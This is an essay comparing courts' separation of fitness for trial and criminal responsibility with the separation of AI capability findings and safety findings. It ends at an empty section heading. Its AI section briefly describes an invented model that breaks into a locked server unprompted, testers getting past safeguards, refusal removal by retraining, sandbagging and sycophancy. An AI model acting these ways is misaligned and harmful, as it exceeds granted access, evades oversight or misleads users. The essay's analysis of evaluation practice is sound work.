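# Should AI capability findings and safety findings be kept separate? The comparison with fitness for trial and criminal responsibility

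## The two questions asked about a defendant and the two asked about a model

Criminal courts ask two separate questions about a defendant's mind. Competence to stand trial, or fitness, concerns whether the defendant can now understand the proceedings and assist a lawyer. Criminal responsibility concerns whether the defendant's mental state at the time of the act allows a court to find him or her guilty of it. The same psychiatrist may examine a defendant on both questions and answer yes to one and no to the other.

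People who test artificial intelligence (AI) models also reach two kinds of conclusion. They find out what a model can do, such as whether it can break into a computer network, and they judge how much harm to expect if a company releases it. Developers often publish both conclusions in a single document, and the two are easily confused. Courts have long kept their own two questions separate, so they are a useful comparison for anyone who commissions, writes or judges a report on an AI model.

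### Two defendants

John Hinckley shot President Ronald Reagan in 1981. He stood trial the following year, which requires a defendant to be fit, and the jury found him not guilty by reason of insanity. The psychiatrist Gutheil (1999) recalled in *A Confusion of Tongues* that Hinckley sat calmly for most of the trial, and that many people following the case at home decided from this that he could not have been insane when he fired. Gutheil thought this a plain mistake. A defendant's behaviour in court may be evidence of his fitness for trial, but not of his state of mind at the time of the act.

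Eric Clark, by contrast, was at first found unfit for trial but was later held criminally responsible. In June 2000 Clark, then 17, shot and killed a police officer who had pulled over his truck in Flagstaff, Arizona. The following March a trial court found him unfit and committed him to a state hospital. Two years later the same court found him competent again and ordered a trial. Nobody disputed that Clark had paranoid schizophrenia, and witnesses testified that he thought "aliens", some of them posing as government agents, were trying to kill him. The judge, sitting without a jury, concluded that the illness had not kept Clark from knowing that his actions were wrong, and convicted him of murder. The Supreme Court recounts this history in *Clark v. Arizona* (2006), which FindLaw reproduces.

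Anyone who inferred that Hinckley was sane because he was fit for trial, or that Clark was insane because he was unfit, would have predicted the wrong verdict. But a court cannot try someone who is unfit, so a defendant like Clark has to recover before it can decide whether he was responsible.

### The test of competence

The competence requirement is old. The *AAPL Practice Resource for the Forensic Psychiatric Evaluation of Competence* (2018), the American Academy of Psychiatry and the Law's guide for examiners, gives one account in which it began with defendants who refused to speak. English courts had juries decide whether a silent defendant was "obstinately mute" or mute by visitation of God, which meant deciding whether the defendant was refusing to take part or was unable to. Obstinate defendants lay under heavier and heavier weights until they answered or died. The others escaped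 this. At first they were people who were literally deaf and mute, and later they included people with mental illness.

The modern American test comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Dusky v. United States* (1960). Milton Dusky was charged with taking a girl across state lines and raping her. Psychiatric evidence at his trial indicated that he could not properly assist his lawyer because of suspicious thoughts, including a belief that he was being framed. The trial judge found him competent anyway because he knew where he was and remembered some events. The Supreme Court held that this was not enough. A defendant must have "sufficient present ability to consult with his lawyer" and be reasonably rational when doing so. He must also have "a rational as well as factual understanding" of the case against him. The justices reversed the conviction and sent the case back for a hearing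 on Dusky's current competence, because they doubted that anyone could reliably reconstruct his condition from more than a year before.

Several of the words in the test carry weight:

- "Present" excludes the defendant's state at the time of the offence, and also his state last spring.
- "Ability" means that a defendant who could work with his lawyer and simply declines to is competent.
- "Rational as well as factual" covers the defendant who can explain what a judge does and what sentence he faces, but who is convinced that the judge belongs to a plot against him. He has the facts and cannot use them.
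- "Sufficient" sets no fixed level. The trial court has to decide whether this defendant's abilities are enough for this case.

The Supreme Court later added in *Drope v. Missouri* (1975) that the defendant must be able to assist in preparing the defence, and that the judge must watch for signs that the defendant has become unfit during the trial. In *Godinez v. Moran* (1993) it refused to set a higher standard for defendants who want to plead guilty or give up their right to a lawyer. A diagnosis alone does not make a defendant unfit. The AAPL Practice Resource lists appeals in which courts upheld findings that defendants with brain damage, intellectual disability or signs of paranoid delusions were competent.

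Ignorance alone does not make a defendant incompetent. If he does not know what perjury is, the examiner or the hospital teaches him, sometimes with a video. Gutheil reserves the word "incompetence" for a lasting impairment that neither explanation nor treatment can remove. The conclusion is therefore about what the defendant can do after reasonable help, rather than how he performs when first examined.

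### The tests of insanity

Sanity is harder to pin down, because American law has no single test for it.

The M'Naghten rule, which English judges laid down in 1843, is the oldest test still in wide use. It gives a defendant a defence if, because of a defect of reason from disease of the mind, he did not know "the nature and quality of the act", or knew what he was doing but did not know that it was wrong. Lawyers call the first cognitive incapacity and the second moral incapacity.

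The American Law Institute's *Model Penal Code sec. 4.01*, part of a model statute that legal scholars drafted in the 1950s for legislatures to copy, is more generous to defendants. It excuses a person who, as a result of mental disease or defect, "lacks substantial capacity" to appreciate the wrongfulness of the conduct or to conform to the law. The defendant need not have been wholly unable to do either. The drafters chose "appreciate" over "know" to cover a defendant who could say that killing is wrong without grasping it personally or emotionally. The conformity clause adds a volitional element, a defence for people who could not control themselves. An abnormality shown only by repeated crime does not count as a mental disease or defect.

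Congress rejected much of this in 1984, when it passed the Insanity Defense Reform Act amid the reforms that followed the Hinckley verdict. Until then, most federal courts had used some form of the Model Penal Code test. The resulting statute, the U.S. Code's *Insanity defense* (2021), requires that a severe mental disease or defect left the defendant "unable to appreciate the nature and quality or the wrongfulness of his acts". According to the U.S. Department of Justice's archived page *637. Insanity*, Congress removed the volitional element and added the word "severe" to exclude conditions such as an immature personality or a pattern of antisocial tendencies.

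Suppose a man with a severe psychotic illness sets fire to a barn. He knows that it is a barn, and he knows and feels that burning it is wrong, but he cannot stop himself. He has a defence under the Model Penal Code test but not under M'Naghten or the federal statute. Two examiners could therefore agree on every fact about his mind and still give opposite opinions on his sanity because their courts use different tests.

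The Supreme Court has twice declined to make insanity tests more uniform. In 1993 Arizona cut its version of the M'Naghten test down to the moral part. Clark argued that the Constitution required both parts, but the Court disagreed. By the count in the *Clark* opinion, 17 states and the federal government then used a recognisable M'Naghten test with both parts, ten states used moral incapacity alone, 14 jurisdictions used a blend that drew on the Model Penal Code, and four states had no affirmative insanity defence. Justice Souter concluded from this variety that the definition of insanity is "substantially open to state choice".

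*Kahler v. Kansas* (2020) took the principle further. James Kahler had shot dead his estranged wife, her grandmother and his two daughters. Kansas lets a defendant use mental illness to show that he lacked the intent the crime requires, but it has no separate defence for someone who meant to kill but did not know that killing was wrong. The Court upheld this approach by six votes to three. KCUR, a Kansas City public radio station, quoted Justice Kagan's reasoning that a ruling for Kahler would have struck down five state laws of this kind and 16 others that test whether the defendant knew the act was illegal, rather than whether he knew it was immoral.

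Justice Breyer, dissenting, imagined two psychotic men, one who shoots a person he takes for a dog and another who shoots a person because he believes a dog commanded it. Kansas law would excuse only the first. *Due Process Clause Does Not Require States to Adopt the M'Naughten Moral...* (2020), a commentary in the journal of the American Academy of Psychiatry and the Law, objects that psychiatrists almost never meet a patient who mistakes a man for a dog, while many have met patients who felt a divine command to act violently. The Kansas rule therefore fails to excuse the more familiar kind of case. That seems a fair criticism of the policy, but it does not affect the constitutional point that legislatures choose the standard and examiners have to work with the one they are given.

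*Clark* also upheld an Arizona rule that expert testimony about mental disease and its effect on a defendant's capacities could count only towards the insanity defence. The judge therefore could not use it to decide whether Clark knew that he was shooting a police officer, which the prosecution had to prove. The majority accepted the rule partly because a diagnosis can lead a jury to assume an incapacity that does not follow from it. The two psychiatrists in the case agreed that Clark had schizophrenia but disagreed on whether he could tell right from wrong. Justice Kennedy dissented, arguing that the illness plainly bore on what Clark knew when he fired, and that a court trying to establish that fact should hear about it.

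### The two determinations compared

Federal law allows the most direct comparison. The table is based on the U.S. Code's *Offenders with Mental Disease or Defect* (2024) and the federal insanity statute, and it includes some constitutional limits on the states.

| | Competence to stand trial | Criminal responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| Time in question | The present, at any point from charge to sentence | The time of the alleged offence |
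| Ground for a finding of unfitness or insanity | Because of mental disease or defect, the defendant cannot understand the proceedings and their consequences, or cannot properly help with the defence | Because of severe mental disease or defect, the defendant could not appreciate what he was doing or that it was wrong |
| Who decides | The judge (in some states, a jury may) | The jury, or the judge if there is no jury |
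| Burden of proof | More likely than not. States may put the burden on the defendant but may not demand clear and convincing evidence | The defendant must prove insanity by clear and convincing evidence |
| If the defendant is fit, or was sane | The case goes ahead | The insanity defence fails, and the verdict turns on the rest of the evidence |
| If the defendant is unfit, or was insane | Hospital treatment, at first for up to four months, and longer only if recovery is likely or until the court disposes of the charges | A verdict of not guilty only by reason of insanity, then commitment until release would no longer create a substantial risk to others |
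| Effect of later recovery | The court can find the defendant fit and set a trial date | None on responsibility, though it may lead to release |

The difference in the burden of proof is large. The Ninth Circuit's *5.6 Insanity*, a model instruction that federal judges in the western states can read to juries, defines clear and convincing evidence of insanity as evidence that makes it "highly probable". A defendant who shows a 60 per cent chance that he is unfit can stop a trial, but showing a 60 per cent chance that he was insane is not enough to establish an insanity defence.

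The same chapter of the U.S. Code also keeps the two answers separate. A court's finding that a defendant is competent must not prejudice a later insanity defence, and neither side may use it as evidence at the trial. Other rules protect this separation at an earlier stage by governing who examines the defendant and what the examiner may pass on.

### The terms for a model

The vocabulary for AI models is newer and less settled. CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, divides AI safety evaluations into those that test a model's outputs ("is the model capable?") and those that test its effect on people and systems in the world ("is the model useful?", chiefly to someone with bad intentions). Under this scheme, even a test of pure ability is called a safety evaluation. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli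 and colleagues, 2026) lists system evaluations and system safety assessment as separate research areas, and it treats a model's capabilities and its propensities as separate things to assess.

Five terms are enough to distinguish the parts of this comparison. In an invented example, a company has built a model that writes and repairs software. The company wants to sell the model to other firms but worries that it could break into computer networks.

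A capability finding is a conclusion about what a model can do when testers have fully drawn out its abilities. For example, testers might give the model hacking tools, let it try each task many times, and train it further so that it stops refusing. If it then gets into eight of ten practice networks, they conclude that it can break into networks of that kind, whether or not it would ever do so for a customer.

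Propensity is how likely the model is to act in a given harmful way when it has the chance. The testers now give it ordinary repair jobs that require a file on a locked server. In three runs out of 500, without being told to, it breaks into the server instead of asking for access.

Safeguards are measures that stop or limit harm. The company trains the model to refuse requests for attacks, filters what customers type, runs a monitor that halts suspicious sessions, and sells only to firms whose identity it has checked. In an exercise called red-teaming, testers then act as criminals and try to get past these safeguards. They succeed in two of 100 attempts.

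A safety finding is a conclusion about the harm to expect from a model in a stated use, given its capabilities, propensities and safeguards. For checked firms working on their own code with the monitor running, the testers conclude that a damaging break-in is unlikely. If the company instead published the model's weights, the numbers that make it up, anyone could run and alter it. The filter and the monitor would be gone, and users could remove the refusals with a little training. The safety finding would then be far worse, even though the capability finding would still be eight networks out of ten.

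The deployment decision is the choice to release, restrict or withhold the model. Testers report the results, but someone with the authority to accept the remaining risk makes the decision. Given the same favourable safety finding, the chief executive might sell to vetted firms and keep the weights private, or she might decline to sell at all because two successes in 100 is more than she will accept.

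The two findings can differ in either direction, as they did for Hinckley and Clark. The invented model is highly capable of harm but reasonably safe in one restricted use. A companion chatbot that could not break into anything might still be unsafe for a user with delusions if it tends to agree with whatever the user believes. Bengio and colleagues include this tendency, which researchers call sycophancy, among their research priorities for protecting consumers.

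CSET cautions that a test may show that a model can supply a piece of dangerous information without showing whether a short search would have found it or whether it would help an attacker. It cites a January 2024 RAND study on planning biological attacks, in which participants' own expertise mattered more to their success than access to a language model did. That result applied to the models of the time, but by July 2026 Bengio and colleagues were reporting that models had overtaken PhD-level experts on some tests of biological and chemical abilities that could be misused, and that users could consistently get around the safeguards. A reader who knew only the capability finding, and not the one about safeguards, could not tell how worried to be.

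### The proposed mapping

Under the proposal, a capability finding corresponds to a finding on fitness for trial, and a safety finding corresponds to a finding on criminal responsibility.

The comparison has some merit. Fitness and capability are both about present ability, and both can change, fitness with treatment and capability with new tools or further training. In both, the examiner has to tell "cannot" from "will not". English juries had to do this with mute defendants, and testers have to do it with a model that may be sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming on a test of its abilities. Responsibility and safety both require someone to judge a much wider body of evidence by a standard that the examiner did not choose. Gutheil calls the competence examination a snapshot and the insanity examination a movie, and a tester might draw much the same contrast between testing a model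 on the practice networks and asking what real customers will do with it over a year.

The comparison is inexact in places, most obviously because a model's capabilities are part of the evidence on its safety, whereas a defendant's fitness today is no evidence of his sanity at the time of the act. If it holds well enough to be useful, a report should state what a model can do as a separate finding, with its own evidence and degree of confidence, and nobody should judge the model's safety from that finding alone.

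It is less clear how far to take the separation. A developer could put the two findings under separate headings and change nothing else, assign them to separate teams, or copy Arizona and restrict which evidence counts towards which finding. Justice Kennedy's objection applies with some force to the last option, since people judging whether a model is safe would be foolish to ignore what it can do. Someone who has to decide on a release quickly may also reasonably want a single judgement from people who have seen all the evidence. The practical question is whether to separate the findings when testers gather the evidence, when they write up their conclusions, or when someone decides on the release.

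## How courts order and separate the two examinations

A judge orders a competence examination when there is doubt about a defendant's fitness, and the doubt need not be strong. In *Pate v. Robinson* (1966) the Supreme Court held that a trial judge must hold a hearing whenever there is a "bona fide doubt" about competence. Robinson was on trial for homicide. A psychiatrist had examined him two or three months earlier and found that he could cooperate with his lawyer, but witnesses described head injuries, hallucinations and "pronounced irrational behavior". The judge refused his lawyer's request for new psychiatric evidence, and the Supreme Court ruled that he should not have. According to the *AAPL Practice Resource for the Forensic Psychiatric Evaluation of Competence*, such a low threshold means that many competent defendants may have to undergo an examination so that courts do not try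 an incompetent one.

The doubt can also arise in the middle of a trial. Drope, the defendant in the 1975 case, was on trial for raping his wife when he shot himself on the second day and spent three weeks in hospital. The judge continued without him, reasoning that Drope had shot himself to avoid the trial. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed the conviction because a psychiatrist's earlier report, the wife's testimony and the suicide attempt had together given the judge enough reason to stop and look into Drope's competence.

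### From the doubt to the decision

States write their own procedures above this constitutional minimum. The American Bar Association (ABA), a national lawyers' organisation, publishes recommendations in its *Criminal Justice Standards on Mental Health* (2016). They do not bind any court, but legislatures borrow from them.

Under these standards, the judge has a continuing duty to raise the question of competence. A prosecutor with a good-faith doubt should ask for an examination, and a defence lawyer may ask for one even if the client objects. Neither side should request an examination for another purpose, such as delaying the case or finding material for sentencing.

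The judge normally waits until there is probable cause for the charge and the defendant has a lawyer who has talked to him. The order should then set out:

- who asked for the examination, and what it is for
- the legal test that the examiner has to apply
- when anyone may disclose or use what the defendant says, and which privileges protect it
- whether the examiner must write a report, what it should cover and who should receive it

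The examiner and the defence lawyer each have to explain the examination's purpose and possible uses to the defendant, as far as he can understand them.

The ABA suggests two weeks for the examination and the report. The examiner addresses competence first. If the examiner considers the defendant competent without need of continued treatment, the report leaves treatment out. Otherwise the examiner adds the cause of the problem, the treatment needed, how likely the defendant is to recover, and how soon. The judge then holds a hearing, unless both sides and the judge agree to skip it, and decides competence before any other question about the defendant's mind. If a defendant insists that he is competent while his own lawyer argues that he is not, the ABA recommends another lawyer to argue the defendant's side.

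An examination of sanity follows a different path, mainly because insanity is a defence and the defendant's side usually has to want it. The ABA's recommendations differ at almost every step:

| | Competence | Mental state at the time of the offence |
|---|---|---|
| Who starts it | The judge, the prosecutor or the defence lawyer | Usually the defence. The prosecution can seek its own under separate rules |
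| Who may examine | A psychiatrist, a doctoral psychologist, or a clinical social worker or psychiatric nurse with a master's degree | In general, only a psychiatrist or a doctoral psychologist |
| Defence lawyer in the room | Entitled to attend | Only if the examiner asks |
| Who sees the report | Both sides, once the judge has checked it for material that should not be there | The defence. The prosecution sees it if the defendant plans to call the expert |
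| Later use of what the defendant said | Only on competence and related treatment, unless the defendant gives up the protection | Allowed if the defendant raises the issue and relies on an expert |

A defence lawyer who privately commissions a sanity examination and dislikes the result can choose not to call the expert, who then need not write a report. But the prosecution sees the competence report whatever it concludes. A competence report that discussed the offence would therefore give prosecutors material that the defence could otherwise have kept private.

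### A separate report on each question

Under the ABA's main rule on separation, Standard 7-3.4(d), an examiner should not assess competence and the defendant's state of mind during the offence in one evaluation, or add any other question to a competence evaluation, unless the defendant requests it or the court orders it for good cause. If one evaluation covers several issues, the examiner should write a separate report on each.

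Under another ABA standard, the competence report should leave out any information or opinion about the defendant's mental condition at the time of the offence, and anything he said about that offence or any other. This is a deliberate exception. In other reports, the ABA wants examiners to include whatever facts their opinion depends on, even incriminating ones.

The rule still allows one psychiatrist to examine a defendant on both questions, provided the psychiatrist writes two separate reports. It is therefore stricter about how findings are reported than about how evidence is gathered. The defendant also has more freedom to combine the examinations than the court, which needs a good reason to do so. A defendant with a strong insanity defence may well want a psychiatrist to look into it at once, while witnesses remember how he was behaving.

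Sometimes an examiner assessing sanity finds that the defendant seems unfit for trial. Suppose a psychiatrist asks a man about the night of a shooting, and he tells her that his lawyer works for the people who are poisoning him. The ABA advises her to notify the defence lawyer. If the court or the prosecution arranged the examination, she should notify them too. The judge can then order a competence examination and decide the question of competence first.

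### Whether the defendant can take part

A sanity examination depends heavily on the defendant, who is often the only witness to what he believed and intended months earlier. If he thinks the examiner is part of a conspiracy, he may refuse to talk, or delusions he has developed since the alleged offense may shape his account of it.

The defendant also has to decide whether to plead insanity, a serious choice because success usually leads to commitment in a hospital. The AAPL Practice Resource includes this among the decisions a defendant may face before trial, and reads the *Godinez* judgment as suggesting that examiners may have to consider whether he can make such decisions. Bolton (2020), a psychiatrist who had carried out both kinds of evaluation in Vermont since 2006, told a state senate committee that it is improper to find a defendant incompetent and sane at the same time, because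 an incompetent defendant cannot take part in his own defence.

This is a good reason not to reach a conclusion too early, particularly one that hurts the defendant, but a much weaker reason to delay collecting evidence. Treatment that restores a defendant's fitness may also remove the symptoms an examiner would want to see, and witnesses forget. If nobody takes notes until he recovers, he could lose the defence that the delay was supposed to protect.

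### *Estelle v. Smith*

*Estelle v. Smith* (1981), which the AAPL Practice Resource recounts, best shows the danger of reusing an examination. While Ernest Smith was in jail in Texas awaiting trial for murder, the court ordered a psychiatrist to examine whether he was competent to stand trial. The psychiatrist found him competent, and the jury convicted him.

The same jury then had to decide Smith's sentence. Under Texas law it could impose death only if it found that he was likely to commit further violent crimes and would be a continuing threat to society. Relying on the competence examination, the psychiatrist testified for the prosecution that Smith had no remorse, was untreatable, and was bound to commit more violent crimes. The jury sentenced Smith to death.

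Smith's appeals in the state courts failed, but a federal district court threw out his death sentence, and the court of appeals and then the Supreme Court agreed. The Supreme Court gave two reasons. First, the Fifth Amendment's protection against self-incrimination applies to sentencing as well as to guilt, and the psychiatrist had not told Smith that he could remain silent or that his words might be used to support a death sentence. Second, the Sixth Amendment gives a defendant the right to a lawyer's help, but Smith's lawyer had not known beforehand that the examination would cover future dangerousness, so Smith had no chance to get advice on whether and how to take part.

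The psychiatrist used his examination of Smith's competence as evidence on another question without telling Smith he would do so. This was a problem whether or not he was right about Smith's competence. A separate written report would not have prevented it, because the psychiatrist testified himself. Smith needed a warning, his lawyer needed notice, and the court needed a limit on later use of the examination.

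Courts have since defined the limits of this protection. In *Buchanan v. Kentucky* (1987), the US Supreme Court allowed the prosecution to use psychiatric evidence when the defendant had raised his own mental condition. The California Supreme Court has held that prosecutors may not use statements from a competence examination to attack a defendant's testimony, with a narrow exception for defendants who raise their own mental condition, such as by pleading insanity. The ABA goes further and recommends sealing the competence report once the court has used it.

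### Incriminating statements in competence reports

Examiners also have to decide how much of the defendant's story to write down, and most guidance recommends very little. A leading textbook, *Psychological Evaluations for the Courts* (2018), recommends that a competence report describe only the quality of the defendant's answer about the events that led to his arrest. At a May 2025 training session for nearly 200 California examiners, a slide said in large red letters not to put incriminating information in reports. The AAPL Practice Resource advises examiners to omit such information "whenever possible", but allows it where the evaluation clinically requires it.

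*The Case for Selective Inclusion of Incriminating Statements in Competency Reports* (2026), published in the AAPL's journal in June, opposes strict exclusion, arguing that the defendant's account of the offence is occasionally the best or only evidence that he is incompetent. In one example, a man says that he killed a demon inside his sister's body in self-defence. His words show that he does not see the act as a wrongful killing and may well reject an insanity defence. A report that mentions only "delusional beliefs regarding the alleged victim" is less likely to convince a sceptical juror. But if he adds that he put the gun in the microwave because microwaves repel demons, the examiner should omit this, because it would give the police a new lead and is not needed to show that he is incompetent.

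The article proposes that examiners ask four questions before including such a statement:

- Can they demonstrate incompetence without it?
- Do they need it to support the opinion in enough detail?
- Does the prosecution already have the information?
- Could it give the prosecution new leads?

The main example is Junior Tejeda, a California defendant whom courts had twice found incompetent because he believed he was the subject of a government mind-control project. He was later found competent on the assumption that he could set these beliefs aside for his defence. At trial he insisted on testifying, against his lawyer's advice, and incriminated himself far more than any examiner's report would have. He told the jury that his "finger pulled the trigger" but that the government had put the thoughts in his mind, and he denied having a mental illness.

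Tejeda's case shows what can happen when a court tries someone like him, but the article acknowledges that his appeal was not about statements missing from a competence report. It gives no case in which such an omission led to a wrong finding, and no estimate of how often that happens. It also relies on the courts' limits on later use. These stop a prosecutor from reading a statement to the jury, but the prosecutor will still know what it says. The four questions reduce that risk, though an examiner may not know everything the police already have. The article is persuasive for the small group of cases it describes, in which nothing else shows the incompetence. It concedes that in most cases examiners can support a finding without such statements, and in those cases the usual advice does the defendant little harm.

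### One conclusion colouring the other

Separate reports may also stop a reader from treating the answer to one question as a hint about the other, as people watching Hinckley in court did. The details in a report can suggest an answer to the other question even when its conclusion does not. A judge who reads in a competence report that the defendant planned the crime carefully may start to doubt that he was insane, before anyone has examined him for insanity.

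Courts sometimes deal with this by admitting only part of the report. Justia's *Vermont v. Gotavaskas* describes a defendant who did not dispute the finding on his competence but objected when the state wanted to admit the whole report. The state argued that the doctor had relied on all of it. The trial court admitted only the doctor's impressions of Gotavaskas and his specific findings on competence. The state had a point, because the more a court removes, the harder it is to check how the doctor reached the conclusion.

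Editing a report does not remove any influence on the examiner, who may have heard the defendant describe a killing shortly before judging whether he is fit for trial. Some data from combined evaluations bear on whether one opinion affects the other.

### Vermont separates the examinations in two steps

Vermont has tried three arrangements in the past decade. The old section 4816 of its criminal code (Justia, *2018 Vermont Statutes*, 2018) required a court-ordered examination to cover both competence and sanity. State representative LaLonde (2021) pointed out in *Mental Health in the Criminal Justice System*, a speech to the Vermont House, that this was often unnecessary because cases commonly raise only one of the two questions.

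Act 57 of 2021 let courts order an examination on competence, on sanity or on both. If a court ordered both, the examiner had to report on them separately. The sanity examination could go ahead only after the defendant was found competent, unless he asked for both to be done at the same time. LaLonde told the House that this language followed the ABA's model. If the sanity examination had to wait, the examiner had to make a reasonable effort to collect and preserve the evidence it would need. This answers the main objection to putting competence first, because evidence can be collected before the sanity examination takes place.

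The same act, Act 57, allowed prosecutors to ask for an examination by their own expert when the court's examiner finds a defendant incompetent. Criminal Legal News' *Vermont Supreme Court* reports an earlier case in which a neutral expert found a defendant named Sharrow unfit in 2016. The prosecution hired its own expert, and the trial court ordered Sharrow to undergo another examination, but the state's supreme court held that he did not have to.

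Vermont adopted the present rule two years later, in Act 28 of 2023. According to the Vermont Office of Legislative Counsel's *Act No. 28 (S. 91)* (2023), the act separated the initial examination of the defendant's competence from any evaluation of his sanity. The current text, in Vermont Statutes Online's *Scope of examination; report; evidence*, refers only to competence. The examiner's report goes to the court, the prosecutor, the defendant and his lawyer, and the state's mental health commissioner. Nobody may use what the defendant said in the examination to prove that he committed a crime or to attack his testimony.

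Legislators made this change largely to shorten the wait for competence evaluations. LaLonde (2023) wrote in *Mental Health in the Criminal Justice System* that an evaluation could take months to begin, and that some defendants might spend that time in prison for crimes they had not committed. Sudhoff-Guerin (2023), in *Psychologists Performing Competency Evaluation*, a memo for the state's medical society and psychiatric association, linked the shortage of examiners to the old practice of performing both evaluations at the same time. She wrote that this is not best practice for a forensic psychiatrist, and that separating the evaluations would make more psychiatrists willing to take on competence work.

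The change also disadvantaged defendants who might plead insanity. The Vermont Legislature's *Bill as Introduced S.91* (2023) made the defendant responsible for hiring an evaluator to establish insanity. Sudhoff-Guerin objected that making defendants pay, unless they were poor, could discourage them from considering the defence. Section 4816 also no longer contains the duty to preserve evidence on sanity or the defendant's option of concurrent examinations. A defendant who takes two years to recover therefore depends much more on his own lawyer to have gathered the evidence in time.

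The Vermont Judiciary Commission on Mental Health and the Courts' *Second Annual Report* (2024) found that competence evaluations were happening much more quickly, and the commission's *Third Annual Report* described greatly improved timelines in 2025 as well. Separation probably helped, but it is impossible to tell from this how much, because Act 28 also allowed psychologists to carry out the evaluations, required lawyers to explain why one was needed, sped up the sharing of records and merged repeat requests about the same person.

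### Who states the final conclusion

Rule 704(b) of the Federal Rules of Evidence bars expert witnesses in federal criminal cases from giving an opinion on whether the defendant had a mental state that is an element of the crime or of a defence. The jury decides that, or the judge if there is no jury. An examiner who has reached a firm view on sanity may therefore be unable to share it with the jury. Congress added the rule in 1984, in the same act that narrowed the federal insanity test.

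If a man with schizophrenia has shot his neighbour, a psychiatrist can testify to the diagnosis, explain how the illness distorts thinking, and report that he had believed for weeks that the neighbour was poisoning his water. She cannot add that he was therefore unable to appreciate that the shooting was wrong. That conclusion applies a legal standard, and her medical training gives her no special authority over how much incapacity should excuse a killing. Jurors can often guess what she thinks, so the rule may influence the verdict less than its wording suggests. But it does make her explain the illness and its effects instead of giving the jury a conclusion.

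The rule does not prevent an examiner from giving an opinion on competence, which is neither an element of a crime nor a defence. It also does not govern what she writes before the trial. When a federal court orders a sanity examination, the U.S. Code requires the examiner's report to include an opinion on whether the defendant was insane, so she may have to write down a conclusion that she cannot repeat to the jury.

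Some jurisdictions require experts to give their opinion on the legal question. In those cases, the ABA advises experts to explain where their clinical expertise ends and how limited the opinion is. It also recommends that judges tell jurors that expert opinions do not bind them and that they should consider the facts and reasoning behind an opinion when deciding how much weight to give it.

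## What happens when one examination answers both questions

Many examiners assess competence and sanity together, although the ABA prefers to keep them apart. If combining the assessments did not affect their opinions, the argument for separation would rest mainly on protecting what the defendant says. Virginia has useful data on this because its examiners record their evaluations on a standard two-page form. Wellbeloved-Stone, Warren and Chauhan (2014) explain in *The Association Between Opinions Concerning Competence to Stand Trial and Sanity* that the form covers the defendant's diagnoses, charges and history, as well as the examiner's hours and opinions.

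### The difference in Virginia

Chauhan, Warren and two colleagues used these forms in a 2015 study, which Palo Alto University's *Common in Practice, Neglected in Research* summarises. They compared 5,731 evaluations from 1990 to 2007. Of these, 54 per cent were combined evaluations, which address both competence and sanity, and the rest covered only one of the two. The opinions differed by type of evaluation, although the researchers had expected no difference. The percentages below come from a later paper by the same group, which Palo Alto University's *Research should Include Consideration of Combined CST and MSO Evaluations* describes. The odds ratios follow from those percentages.

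| Examiner's opinion | When the evaluation covered only that question | When it covered both | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incompetent | 36.6% | 13.8% | 3.6, higher in competence-only evaluations |
| Insane | 12.2% | 15.0% | 1.3, higher in combined evaluations |

The odds of an opinion are the share of cases in which examiners reached it divided by the share in which they did not. For incompetence, the odds were about 0.58 (36.6 to 63.4) in competence-only evaluations and about 0.16 (13.8 to 86.2) in combined ones, a ratio of 3.6. An opinion of incompetence was only about 2.7 times as likely in competence-only evaluations (36.6 per cent against 13.8 per cent), not 3.6 times. The same calculation for insanity gives odds of 0.18 and 0.14, and a ratio of 1.3.

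For every 100 defendants, competence-only evaluations produced about 23 more opinions of incompetence than combined ones, and combined evaluations produced about three more opinions of insanity than sanity-only ones. The researchers call the effect on insanity small. The difference on competence is large and has serious consequences, since an incompetent defendant usually goes to hospital instead of to trial. If combining the questions caused the whole difference, about 700 of the roughly 3,100 combined evaluations in the sample would have ended in an opinion of incompetence had the examiner considered only competence.

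The summary of the 2015 study gives a doubtful figure of 87.8 per cent for the share of defendants in combined evaluations whom examiners considered both competent and sane. If 13.8 per cent were incompetent, at most 86.2 per cent can have been competent. The figure may be a slip, since 87.8 per cent is also what remains after subtracting the 12.2 per cent considered insane in sanity-only evaluations. The abstract does confirm that "competent and sane" was the most common pair of opinions.

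### Did combining the questions cause it?

Lawyers and courts chose which type of evaluation each defendant received, so assignment was not random and probably depended on the defendant. Chauhan and colleagues suggest that a lawyer who asks for a combined evaluation may mainly want mitigating material for a plea bargain, while one who asks only about competence may really doubt that the client can go to trial.

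In *When is a capitally charged defendant incompetent to stand trial?*, Freedman (2009) writes that defence lawyers in some places commonly question a client's competence for another tactical reason, to get a free mental health evaluation. He bases this on anecdotes and records from after conviction. He thinks the tactic is a bad idea, particularly in death penalty cases. He also cites research on other cases, in which lawyers who suspected that a client was incompetent usually did not request an evaluation, possibly because settling the question can take longer than the maximum sentence the client faces.

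This kind of selection could explain both differences in the table. Defendants whose lawyers ask only about competence are likely to be visibly ill now, while those whose lawyers ask only about sanity are likely to be well enough that nobody doubts their fitness. Defendants who get combined evaluations may fall somewhere in between. We would then expect fewer of them to be incompetent than in the competence-only group, and slightly more to be insane than in the sanity-only group, even if examiners kept the two questions separate.

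The details of the 2015 study fit this explanation fairly well. In competence-only evaluations, examiners more often found defendants incompetent if the charge was nonviolent or the defendant had not been taking their medication at the time of the offence. Neither factor was associated with incompetence in combined evaluations. The competence-only group seems to have included many people with long-standing mental illness who had stopped their medication and faced minor charges. Lawyers would be unlikely to consider an insanity defence for these defendants, because it usually makes sense only for a serious charge.

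Besides selection, the examiner's own reasoning could have lowered the rate of incompetence in combined evaluations. An examiner who has just heard a defendant give an orderly account of the offence may conclude that the defendant could give his lawyer the same account. An examiner who also has to give an opinion on sanity may, without noticing, require stronger evidence before finding the defendant incompetent, because that finding would cast doubt on the rest of the interview. The data count against the simplest kind of influence, however, in which signs of illness relevant to one question lead the examiner to find impairment on the other. That should have raised both rates, but the rate of incompetence was much lower.

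Differences between examiners complicate the comparison further. *Competency to stand trial evaluations* (Murrie, Gardner and Torres, 2020) reviewed 3,644 later reports by 126 Virginia examiners. The overall rate of incompetence was 38.8 per cent, but individual examiners' rates ranged from 9.1 to 76.8 per cent. Some of that range must reflect differences among the defendants each examiner saw, including whether they had already had treatment to restore competence. Even so, if the examiners who rarely find incompetence also did most of the combined evaluations, those evaluations would show a lower rate of incompetence even if combining the two questions had no effect. A few examiners can strongly affect the comparison, as one examiner did 922 of the 5,998 combined evaluations that the same group collected for its later paper.

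The Virginia figures therefore show an association. Palo Alto University's *Conducting competent research on competency and sanity* reports that other studies that include combined evaluations have also found low rates of incompetence. The pattern is probably not limited to Virginia, then, but lawyers in other states could be selecting clients in the same way.

### A study that would settle it

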